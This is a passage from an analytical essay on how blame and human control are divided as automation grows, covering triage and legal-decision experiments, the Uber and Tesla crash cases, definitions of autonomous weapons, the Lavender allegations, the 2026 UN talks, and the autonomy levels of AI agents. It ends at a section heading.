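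A hospital could measure what its reviewers contribute by deliberately inserting errors and counting how many they catch. Airport security similarly adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage. Bainbridge warned against artificially making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. The hospital would therefore need to insert few errors, reveal them immediately and make sure none could affect a patient's treatment.

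## Who is held responsible when something goes wrong

When a supervisor misses a machine's mistake and somebody gets hurt, how people assign blame bears on whether assistance and autonomy differ in degree or in kind. If people blame the human a little less with each task the machine takes over, they are treating the difference as gradual. If the human's share of the blame stays level and then drops sharply at some point, they apparently see a threshold there.

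People's judgements don't settle who should be blamed, though. Surveys show whom the public blames, and court records show whom judges and juries blame, but both the public and the courts can be unfair.

### A nurse in, on and out of the loop

A conference abstract from 2026, *In the loop, out of sync*, reports two online experiments about a hospital where AI software sorts arriving patients by urgency. The software wrongly gives one patient a low priority, and the patient dies. Participants rated the responsibility of the software, the nurse who operates it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

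In one experiment, 260 people read versions of the story that differed only in the nurse's place in the loop. They held her about equally responsible whether the software needed her authorisation or she just stepped in when necessary. Their ratings of her responsibility fell sharply only when she was out of the loop, presumably because few people blame someone for an error she had no chance to stop. The drop was at least 1.39 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating in that group was lower than about nine in ten ratings in either of the others. Ratings of the IT staff and the board also changed only in this version, by at least 0.73 standard deviations, while the software's rating hardly changed.

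This result weakens the case for putting the moral threshold at approval, since participants seemed not to care whether the nurse had to approve a decision or could only veto it. With fewer than 100 people per version, the experiment could have missed a small difference. It also can't show how suddenly blame changes between "on" and "out", because no participant read about a nurse who had two seconds to object.

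The other experiment had 520 participants and also varied whether the software met the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. When it didn't, people blamed the IT staff and the board more. This effect is pronounced according to the abstract, but it accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3 per cent for the board, after allowing for the experiment's other factors. Whether the software met the conditions made no significant difference to how much people blamed the nurse. That seems harsh, since a nurse has a better excuse when her software doesn't respond to the reasons that matter than when it usually does.

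### When the machine does more of the thinking

Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, found a more gradual pattern. They asked 300 adults to judge a fictional legal decision that had given too little weight to mitigating information. Each participant read one of three versions, and in all three a human reviewer made the final decision on the recommendation.

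With low AI involvement, the program only searched for and organised documents, and the reviewer assessed the evidence and wrote the recommendation. With moderate involvement, the program drafted a recommendation with reasons, and the reviewer could inspect, revise or reject the draft. With high involvement, the program did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors before confirming the result. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

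| AI involvement | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility | Reviewer's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.56 | 1.99 | 5.07 |
| Moderate | 4.44 | 3.22 | 3.94 |
| High | 3.87 | 4.76 | 3.32 |

In the high version, participants held the program more responsible than the person, even though the person had confirmed its work.

The reviewer's responsibility rating fell about twice as far from the low to the moderate version as from moderate to high, but the first step was also a larger increase in how involved participants thought the program was. Their ratings of its involvement rose by 1.99 points at the first step and 1.44 at the second. For each point of perceived involvement, responsibility therefore fell by about 0.56 points at the first step and 0.40 at the second. People may still react most strongly when a machine starts to recommend, but the evidence for this is weaker once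 the uneven steps are taken into account, because the decline slows much less.

The two studies got different results because they varied different things. In the hospital study, the nurse's formal power changed between two positions in the loop while the software did the same job, and the nurse's blame barely changed while the AI's rating stayed flat. In the legal study, a human always had the last word while the program took over more of the reasoning, and the human's blame fell steadily while the AI's rating rose steeply. People may care both about whether someone could have stopped a decision and about how much of the thinking that person did. If so, a nurse who authorises decisions without examining them might get less blame than one who examines them and makes the same mistake, but neither study tested this.

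Liu and Li's results can't show which feature of their scenarios mattered, because the program's abilities, the reviewer's authority and her chances to intervene all changed together. To measure control, they asked participants about powers that the stories had just described, so the ratings may partly measure how carefully participants had read. Their responsibility score also combined blame, legal responsibility and the duty to prevent errors, although a person can have one of these without the others.

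The study's records also have gaps. Of 318 candidates, 18 did not make it into the final sample, and Liu and Li can't establish whether any of them had already read a scenario. The differences between the groups are large enough that the 18 missing people probably don't explain them. Liu and Li also could not recover the exact method of random assignment, the dates or the language of the questionnaire, so other researchers would struggle to repeat the study exactly.

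Neither study shows a sudden change in blame at the line between assistance and autonomy. Liu and Li found a decline in blame within decision support, where a human always makes the final decision. The blame placed on the nurse changed sharply when she could no longer intervene, but a driver using adaptive cruise control and the person in a Level 3 car can both still intervene.

### Cars with two drivers

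Earlier experiments had looked at blame for car crashes. In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues told participants about fatal accidents in which a human and a machine shared control of a car, with one driving and the other able to step in. If only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human. The researchers worried that juries would therefore let carmakers off too lightly, and suggested that national rules might work better than leaving safety standards to the courts.

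Two years later, Niek Beckers and colleagues tested whether people excuse a driver whose car has made it harder for her to respond. Participants recognised that she was less able to avoid the crash, but still put most of the blame on her. This fits the hospital experiment, where poor design increased the blame on other people without reducing the blame on the nurse.

### The moral crumple zone

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest person may take the blame despite having had little control over it. She called such a person a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone collapses in a collision to protect the people inside, a person who takes the blame protects the system's reputation and the companies behind it.

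One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Many accounts stressed the pilots' errors, but Elish pointed out that automation had left them with little practice for taking back control, a danger Bainbridge had described in industrial plants.

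To call someone a moral crumple zone is to claim that she takes more blame than her control over the outcome warrants, while others who had more control take less. Taking most of the blame isn't enough to make her one, because she may deserve it. A surgeon who operates drunk deserves most of the blame even if machines assist in the operation. To test the claim, we need to know what each party could have done.

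### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own automated driving system and employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit at the wheel and take over if necessary. Vasquez had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and looked up only about a second before the collision.

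The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it lost track of where she was heading. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing. The software identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited another second before acting because Uber had added a delay to prevent needless braking. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, and a few months before the crash it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

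The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and lack of measures against their complacency contributed to the crash. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber as a company, but Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

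The case fits Elish's description only in part. Vasquez had more than a little control over the car, since the NTSB thought that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Watching the road was also her job, so it would be strange to say she deserved no blame. But several people at Uber had made decisions that left her attention as almost the only safeguard, and psychologists had known for decades how unreliable such attention is. The outcome was unfair mainly because she was the only person to face a criminal charge.

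Nor was there a responsibility gap in the philosophers' sense, because several people were at fault, as in the Herald of Free Enterprise disaster.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In a later case, a jury explicitly divided the blame. The pretrial *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts and the points on which the two sides disagreed.

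On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, switched on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour on that road, but McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 while the car continued to steer. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

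The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Chevrolet, but it gave no audible warning and never applied its emergency brakes. About a minute earlier, the dashboard had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it. He accepted that a driver looking ahead could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet. At his speed, that would have given him about 11 seconds.

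McGee also admitted he knew it was his job to watch for stop signs. But he had expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car, and Tesla had encouraged high expectations, claiming in one advertisement that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". There was no evidence that McGee had seen that advertisement, and he didn't think Elon Musk's claims had influenced his decision to buy the car.

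In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the two main complaints about the design were that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't meant for and did too little to make sure they paid attention.

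The jury set compensation for the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's 33 per cent share was about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, about a quarter of what it now owed.

Judge Beth Bloom ruled in February that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia backed Tesla in July, asking the appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. After the trial, Tesla (2025) had asked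 for no punitive damages or, failing that, a limit equal to its share. The table compares these outcomes, assuming the compensation stays the same.

| Punitive damages | Tesla would pay in total |
|---|---|
| $200 million, as the jury decided | About $243 million |
| Three times Tesla's share of the compensation | About $170 million |
| Equal to that share | About $85 million |
| None | About $43 million |

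The appeal was still open in November 2026, when Tesla again urged the court to throw out the verdict and blamed the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). A higher court may still reject the jury's division of fault.

Even so, the verdict departs from the simple rule in Fernández Llorca's scheme that the human is fully responsible at Level 2. It also goes against the prediction that juries would be lenient toward the machine's maker. The jurors blamed the driver more than Tesla, as participants in the 2020 experiment probably would have, but the punitive damages left Tesla owing a very large sum.

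The outcome depended heavily on who the victim was. Most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers, as Marquette University Law School points out, and in most states a driver with 67 per cent of the fault would have collected nothing from Tesla. A jury can assign any percentage of fault, but the law in many of those states sets a cutoff, so a driver who is 49 per cent at fault can recover 51 per cent of his losses and one who is 51 per cent at fault gets nothing. A carmaker could therefore owe a large sum to a bystander's family and nothing to a driver's family for the same design mistake.

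### The last five seconds and the previous three months

Both sides in the Tesla case accepted that McGee was better placed than the company to prevent the crash in the last five seconds. That is a strong reason for giving him the larger share of responsibility. He was also not a moral crumple zone in the full sense, because he had control and gave it up to look for a phone.

But Tesla had held a different kind of control for much longer. In the three months that McGee owned the car, it had withdrawn Autopilot 23 times because he wasn't paying attention. He often restored it by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive. Tesla had already withdrawn it once on the day of the crash, and one more warning would have led it to do so again. According to the District Court's order, Tesla recorded this misuse without significantly restricting his use of the feature. The American road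 safety regulator, NHTSA, later concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers were too weak for a system that inspired so much confidence.

It is less certain whether stricter checks would have saved Benavides Leon. An expert for the victims thought that a remedy from a later recall would probably have suspended McGee's use of Autopilot that day. But the victims' experts also conceded that his phone might have distracted him in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. One reply is that a driver in an ordinary car has to keep steering while he reaches for a phone on the floor, so he may decide to leave it there. Even so, the link between Tesla's design and this death is the weakest part of the case against the company.

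Tesla maintains that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit*, which supports Tesla, adds an argument about incentives. The victims claimed that this car needed cameras to monitor the driver and limits on where it could steer itself because it had Autopilot, not that every car needs them. A company could therefore reduce its risk of being sued by offering no assistance at all, and the brief warns that people would die as a result.

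It seems right that the duty depends on the assistance. Bathers may swim further out when they see a lifeguard, so a beach owner who employs one has to make sure he stays awake, even if the owner had no duty to employ him. A company that sells automated steering also changes how drivers behave, and it can find out how more easily than any one driver can. The worry about incentives is more serious for automatic emergency braking, which has a good safety record, than for partial automation like Autopilot, whose benefit Cicchino could not confirm. Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026) reports that lawyers who represent injured people go further and say liability encourages companies to invent safer products.

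MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* gives some reason to doubt that blaming supervisors makes them more careful, which might otherwise be another reason to blame them. In a study of when drivers would take back control of a self-driving vehicle, people generally accepted that they were responsible, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take over if something went wrong. The more they trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay aware of their surroundings. The study asked people questions and did not observe them driving, but its results suggest that a driver can sincerely accept responsibility and still not watch the road.

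A fair division would therefore consider what each party could have done at every stage, not only in the final seconds. Vasquez and McGee could have looked up. Uber could have kept a second operator in the car, and Tesla could have locked a driver out after his fifth or tenth lapse. Blaming the companies for these decisions doesn't require blaming the drivers less, because responsibility isn't a fixed quantity. A jury's percentages have to add up to 100 because they divide compensation for the victims' losses, which come to a fixed sum.

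Legislators can also change in advance how blame is divided. A Florida bill would have limited what the makers of driver-assistance systems owe, but Electrek reports that it died in committee in March 2026. Britain's immunity for a user-in-charge instead shifts blame from the user toward the maker, though it would not have covered McGee, who had to supervise his car.

Dividing blame requires knowing what the machine did, and the company usually holds the records. Tesla told the victims' lawyers that certain data from the crash did not exist, but an independent researcher later recovered it. Tesla denies any cover-up and points out that the judge rejected an accusation of bad faith before the trial. But Electrek reports that she penalised the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations over the data. Drivers can usually offer only their memory of a crash, and McGee told the emergency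 operator within minutes that he hadn't been looking.

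## Weapons and targeting support

In war, whether a system counts as assistive or autonomous may determine whether any special rules apply to it. For more than a decade, governments have discussed restrictions on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Those restrictions would not cover software that recommends a target to an officer, who then orders the strike. An army could therefore exempt much of its targeting software by having a person approve each attack, however little that person contributes to the decision.

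The general law of war applies to both assistance systems and autonomous systems. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The dispute is about which systems also need specific rules.

### Where the definitions put the line

The US Department of Defense sets out its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the current definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator can override. The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous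 if it engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, such as a missile that steers itself to a tank chosen by a gunner. The 2012 version said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped "human", but the directive still defines an operator as a person.

By this standard, a weapon is autonomous if it attacks unless somebody stops it, rather than waiting for approval, even when an attentive person is supervising. The standard for cars is looser, since adaptive cruise control counts as assistance although it changes the car's speed without asking the driver to approve each adjustment.

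The American definition may soon change. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The update was due in early September, but the department does not appear to have published one.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, adopted a similar definition in 2021, under which an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A person switches the weapon on, but its sensors trigger the attack when they detect something that fits a general target profile, so the user doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Simple devices can meet this definition, and the ICRC regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

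A third definition came out of the UN talks in September 2026. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that it covers one or more weapons that can together identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. In an automatically generated UN transcript, the chair explains that the definition depends on what a system can do, not what its makers designed it to do. A weapon that can choose its own targets would therefore still be covered if an army ordered its crews to choose them.

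Diplomats also disagreed about groups of targets. An officer might pick out a column of vehicles and leave the weapon to select which of them to hit. The draft said a weapon was not autonomous if a person had determined the "specific group of targets". In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate, Bangladesh's delegate asks for "a group of specific targets" instead, because a specific group might be a broad category from which the machine picks individual targets. Ireland's delegate considers the whole exception a loophole. The officer's original judgement about the group becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates.

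The chair interpreted the exception as covering a grouping that the attack's planners have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, but not a class of objects, such as all the tanks in a valley, within which the weapon selects the targets.

All three definitions therefore ask who picks the particular target, and none of them covers a program that proposes targets for people to attack.

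### One strike, two arrangements

An army that wants to destroy a mobile rocket launcher could use targeting support or an autonomous weapon. The table shows what people do at each step with either one.

| Step | Targeting support | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Drones and other sensors collect it; analysts can check it and ask for more | People supply a target profile before launch; the weapon's sensors do the rest |
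| Naming a target | Software proposes an object; an officer accepts or rejects it | The weapon picks an object that fits the profile |
| Assessing civilian harm | Software may estimate it; an officer judges whether it is acceptable for this target | People judge it in advance for the whole area and period |
| Approving | A commander approves this strike | A commander approves the launch without knowing the particular target |
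| Firing | A person fires or gives the order | The weapon attacks |

People make decisions in both cases, but with targeting support their last decision is about a particular launcher, while with the autonomous weapon it is about launchers in general. *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari and published by the Lieber Institute, describes how an operator can send an existing weapon, the Israeli-made Harpy, into an area without knowing where any target is. The Harpy circles, searches for radar signals, compares them with a library of enemy air-defence radars and dives on a match, or breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. People have decided that such radars are lawful targets, compiled the library and set how close a match must be, but the weapon finds the particular radar and determines that it matches.

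This matters legally because attackers must do everything feasible to verify what they are attacking. Sari divides that duty into four tasks: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether a type of object is a lawful target, and confirming that the object about to be hit is of that type. Rocket launchers, for example, are lawful targets, but the attacker must still confirm that the object a sensor has detected is a launcher and not a civilian vehicle. People who choose the target themselves can finish all four tasks before launch, but if the weapon chooses, the last task has to wait until the weapon is in the air.

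### Whether people can verify a target in advance

The ICRC and Sari draw opposite conclusions from this. The ICRC holds that only people may decide whether an attack is lawful. Since nobody intervenes after an autonomous weapon is switched on, its user must be satisfied at that moment that every strike it might make would be lawful. Sari objects that this requirement would rule out far more than the ICRC wants to ban.

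1. Attackers have to verify the particular object they attack.
2. An autonomous weapon has no particular target until after launch.
3. If only people may verify targets, and nobody can intervene after launch, nobody can verify the target of an autonomous weapon.
4. No autonomous weapon could then be lawful, yet the ICRC proposes to ban only some of them.

Sari concludes that the law must allow machines to do part of the verification. The weapon could instead require human approval before attacking, but this would slow it down and remove much of the point of having it. It could break off whenever civilians or civilian objects might be harmed, but this would make it much less useful. Having it assess whether civilian harm would be excessive would require abilities that Sari accepts current systems lack.

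For narrow uses, the ICRC can reasonably reply that the law requires only what is feasible, and that an officer who confines a weapon to enemy warships on an empty stretch of sea for an hour may already know enough about anything it could hit. In a city, where vehicles and people come and go, nobody could know this in advance. Sari's argument is therefore strongest against the wide uses that the ICRC's proposed limits on area and duration would already prevent.

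The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two further limits. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a soldier who fits the target profile may be wounded or trying to surrender. The other would allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Other objects may stop being military targets before the strike, as when a bus that carried soldiers in the morning returns to civilian use.

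Neither side denies that a person who approves each strike can check its target. This is the best legal reason for drawing the line where the definitions do, but it depends on the person actually checking.

### The allegations about Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call about a program called Lavender. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, alleged that early in the war in Gaza the program had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army let officers treat its output almost as an order. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack, mostly to check that the person was a man. According to the investigation, the army knew that the program was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Sources also said that the army had permitted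 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

The Israeli military denied this account in a statement that the Guardian published. It said it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom soldiers could attack. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that procedures required an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm.

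The two accounts differ on whether people checked Lavender's output, and outsiders can't easily settle this because the army holds the records. But in both accounts, Lavender attacked no one by itself. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) warns against confusing it with an autonomous weapon and classes it as algorithmic support for identifying targets. A ban limited to autonomous weapons would therefore not cover the alleged practice.

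If the 20-second figure were typical, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At ten minutes each, the work would take more than two years of eight-hour days with no days off. The content of the check matters as much as its length. Suppose 10 of every 100 people on a list are there by mistake. If all 10 are men, an officer who checks only whether each person is a man will not remove any of them.

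### Why support systems might need equal scrutiny

The allegations suggest why some people want the same scrutiny for both kinds of system. A wrong recommendation can lead to someone's death, just as an autonomous weapon's error can. Systems can also produce recommendations faster than anyone can examine them, and automation bias makes a hurried officer likely to accept them. Prompt Media reports campaigners' warnings that operators may end up confirming targets automatically, without real control over the decision.

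Whether a system is autonomous or only assists people is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A list of names matched to home addresses is only decision support, yet it may put far more civilians at risk than an autonomous Harpy searching for radars over open sea. The Harpy may even meet the tracking and tracing conditions for human control better than the list does, if its commander understands it and has restricted it to targets she has good reason to destroy.

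Some of the ICRC's reasons for restricting autonomous weapons also apply to target lists. Ireland's delegate worried that an officer's judgement goes out of date while a weapon is flying. Similarly, a name can stay on a list after the evidence for it has changed, and the person may have moved into a house with a different family. An officer can recheck the list before the strike, which is an advantage over an autonomous weapon only if she has the time and a duty to do so.

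CSIS goes further and proposes treating the "kill chain", the software that links finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. This would stop an army from splitting one process into several programs that each count only as support. But the definition might be too broad, because the chain also includes maps and programs that schedule drone flights. A narrower rule could cover software that proposes particular people or objects for attack, and require armies to test how often their reviewers reject planted errors.

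### What a human approval can still change

An officer who approves a strike has a duty to verify the target, even if the approval is quick. If she really did authorise strikes after 20 seconds without looking at the evidence, a court could ask whether she had done everything feasible to verify the target, and whether her commanders had made that impossible. With an autonomous weapon, nobody decided on that particular target, so a court would have to ask whether the launch was reasonable. Sparrow's requirement that someone be able to answer for a killing is therefore easier to meet with a support system, though it would be unfair to blame only the officer if the army gave her 20 seconds.

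An officer can also refuse to approve a strike because she notices that the man in the picture is carrying a child, or knows that the building became a shelter last week. A weapon can break off an attack too, but only for reasons that its designers foresaw or its training covered. Requiring approval also slows an army down a little, because every strike takes up somebody's attention. That gives people time to notice when a whole list of targets is wrong.

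These advantages are real but mostly conditional. The possibility of refusing does little for the people on the list if officers almost never refuse, or if their superiors punish them for it. The legal advantage is less conditional, because a duty still binds people who neglect it, and victims or prosecutors can appeal to it afterwards. Separate rules for weapons that choose their own targets therefore seem right. But the moral case for leaving support systems out of any new rules depends on how armies use them, which the definitions don't take into account.

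### What governments and companies said in 2026

American officials described human control in different ways during the year. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the Pentagon quietly revised its targeting doctrine in April. In the new text, the Pentagon expects to move from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems", but acknowledges that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. In the terms used for other machines, the person would move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop".

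Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This may be true of current practice, but Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy contains no human-in-the-loop requirement, though officials often cite one. Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander could exercise that judgment when launching a weapon that then picks its own target.

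A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concerned the same distinction. In February the Pentagon pressed the company to make its models available for any lawful purpose. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give up two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. He said that today's models were not reliable enough to run such weapons, though he accepted that the weapons might one day be vital to national defence. He did not object to military use in general, and noted that the department already used Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning. A Pentagon spokesman said the department did not want to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company set the terms. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

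Amodei's objection was about reliability, so it would weaken as models improve. It also leaves targeting support permitted, even though an unreliable model can recommend the wrong house as easily as it can attack it. When the model only recommends a target, somebody might catch the mistake before the attack.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. It said the military could not use its models to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract wording it published forbids this only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since the policy does not require a person to approve each strike, the restriction may be narrower than it sounds, and revising the policy could change what it forbids. OpenAI also relied on a technical safeguard, running its models only in the cloud and not on the weapons. That makes it harder to use a model in a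 drone that has lost its radio link, but a model in the cloud could still choose targets for a drone that is still connected.

### The UN talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block a new rule.

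An expert group finished three years of work on the night of 4 September 2026 with a text that all its members accepted. It contains the definition described above and affirms that compliance with the law requires human judgement and control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) complains that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. These countries got the group to remove a reference to ethics and the requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

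Losing those four requirements matters even to people who, like Sari, would let machines do some of the verification. Writing just before the session, he argued that people should delegate a check only if they can anticipate how the machine will do it and account afterwards for how it was done. Without such a condition, his position gives commanders much more freedom than he intended.

States also disagreed about what they had accepted. Türkiye's delegate said that human control should not mean constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, and that the text should not become the basis of a binding treaty. The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

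In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Campaigners wanted November's review conference to set a deadline. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, and Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries formally proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. The proposal failed, and ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as its main opponents.

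The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. According to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026), experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. If states keep September's definition, even a binding treaty would not cover software that only recommends targets, which would still be governed by the general law of war and each army's own rules.

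## Software assistants that become agents

A computer user can change a setting to make a software assistant carry out actions instead of only recommending them. The same language model can suggest a command for the user to type, ask permission to run it, or run it while the user is away. An army, by contrast, usually has to build or buy something new to go from software that recommends targets to a weapon that attacks them.

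On its own, a language model only takes in and produces text. An assistant built on one can describe flights to Lisbon, but the user has to book them. Zhu and Cai (2026) explain in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that such a model becomes an agent through the software around it, known as a harness. The harness connects the model to tools such as a web browser, returns the results to it, tracks the task, and limits what the model may do without asking. The model chooses a step, the harness carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next one, until the task is finished or something stops the process.

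Not everyone uses "agent" this way. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no accepted definition, even among the leading companies. OpenAI's definition covers "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's requires the model to direct its own process and its use of tools. A program that works through a fixed list of steps could meet the first definition but not the second. Lassiter and Bent also cite research in which users were wrong about when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to give it instructions because they didn't know how far it would go.

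In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the same model could work with or without a person in the loop on the same day, depending on the permission settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes default settings under which the user had to approve every command and every change to a file. The auto mode that the company introduced in March makes these decisions for her, with safeguards that check each action before it runs. She can also switch off the permission prompts altogether.

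### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as how far its designers intend it to operate without the user's involvement. They distinguish five levels, each named after the user's remaining role.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request, or suggests actions | The whole plan and every decision |
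| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | The shared plan; she can take over the agent's work |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for preferences and advice | She can comment, pause it or request changes, but perhaps not take over |
| 4 | Approver | Does the work, stopping only at obstacles and consequential actions | Approvals, refusals and passwords |
| 5 | Observer | Makes all the decisions | An emergency off-switch |

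These names can mislead, since Feng and colleagues place OpenAI's Operator product at level 2. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses Feng and colleagues' levels to sort agents by risk and calls for stricter governance at higher levels.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. They illustrate this with an imaginary agent that has the same model, tools and request at each of their five levels of autonomy and differs only in how it involves the user. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before each action, while a weak one can run unattended on a simple task. The distinction matters for safety tests of whether an agent can do something dangerous alone. An agent that needs a single click of approval to earn money may not pass such a test, yet be about as risky as one that needs no approval.

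"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular setting. Adding a new tool could invalidate the certificate. To determine an agent's level, evaluators would give it a set of tasks, first with no help and then with increasing help, to find how much it needs to complete them. But this test also measures capability. A poor agent designed to run alone would need a lot of help to pass, so it would receive a low autonomy rating even though it could still run alone and fail. A certifier would do better to check which actions the software running the agent lets it take without a person's involvement.

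Their definition of "user" also includes other AI agents. An agent could therefore rank as low as level 2 because it constantly consults another agent, even with no human involved. The levels measure human participation only if the user is human.

### What the agent can reach

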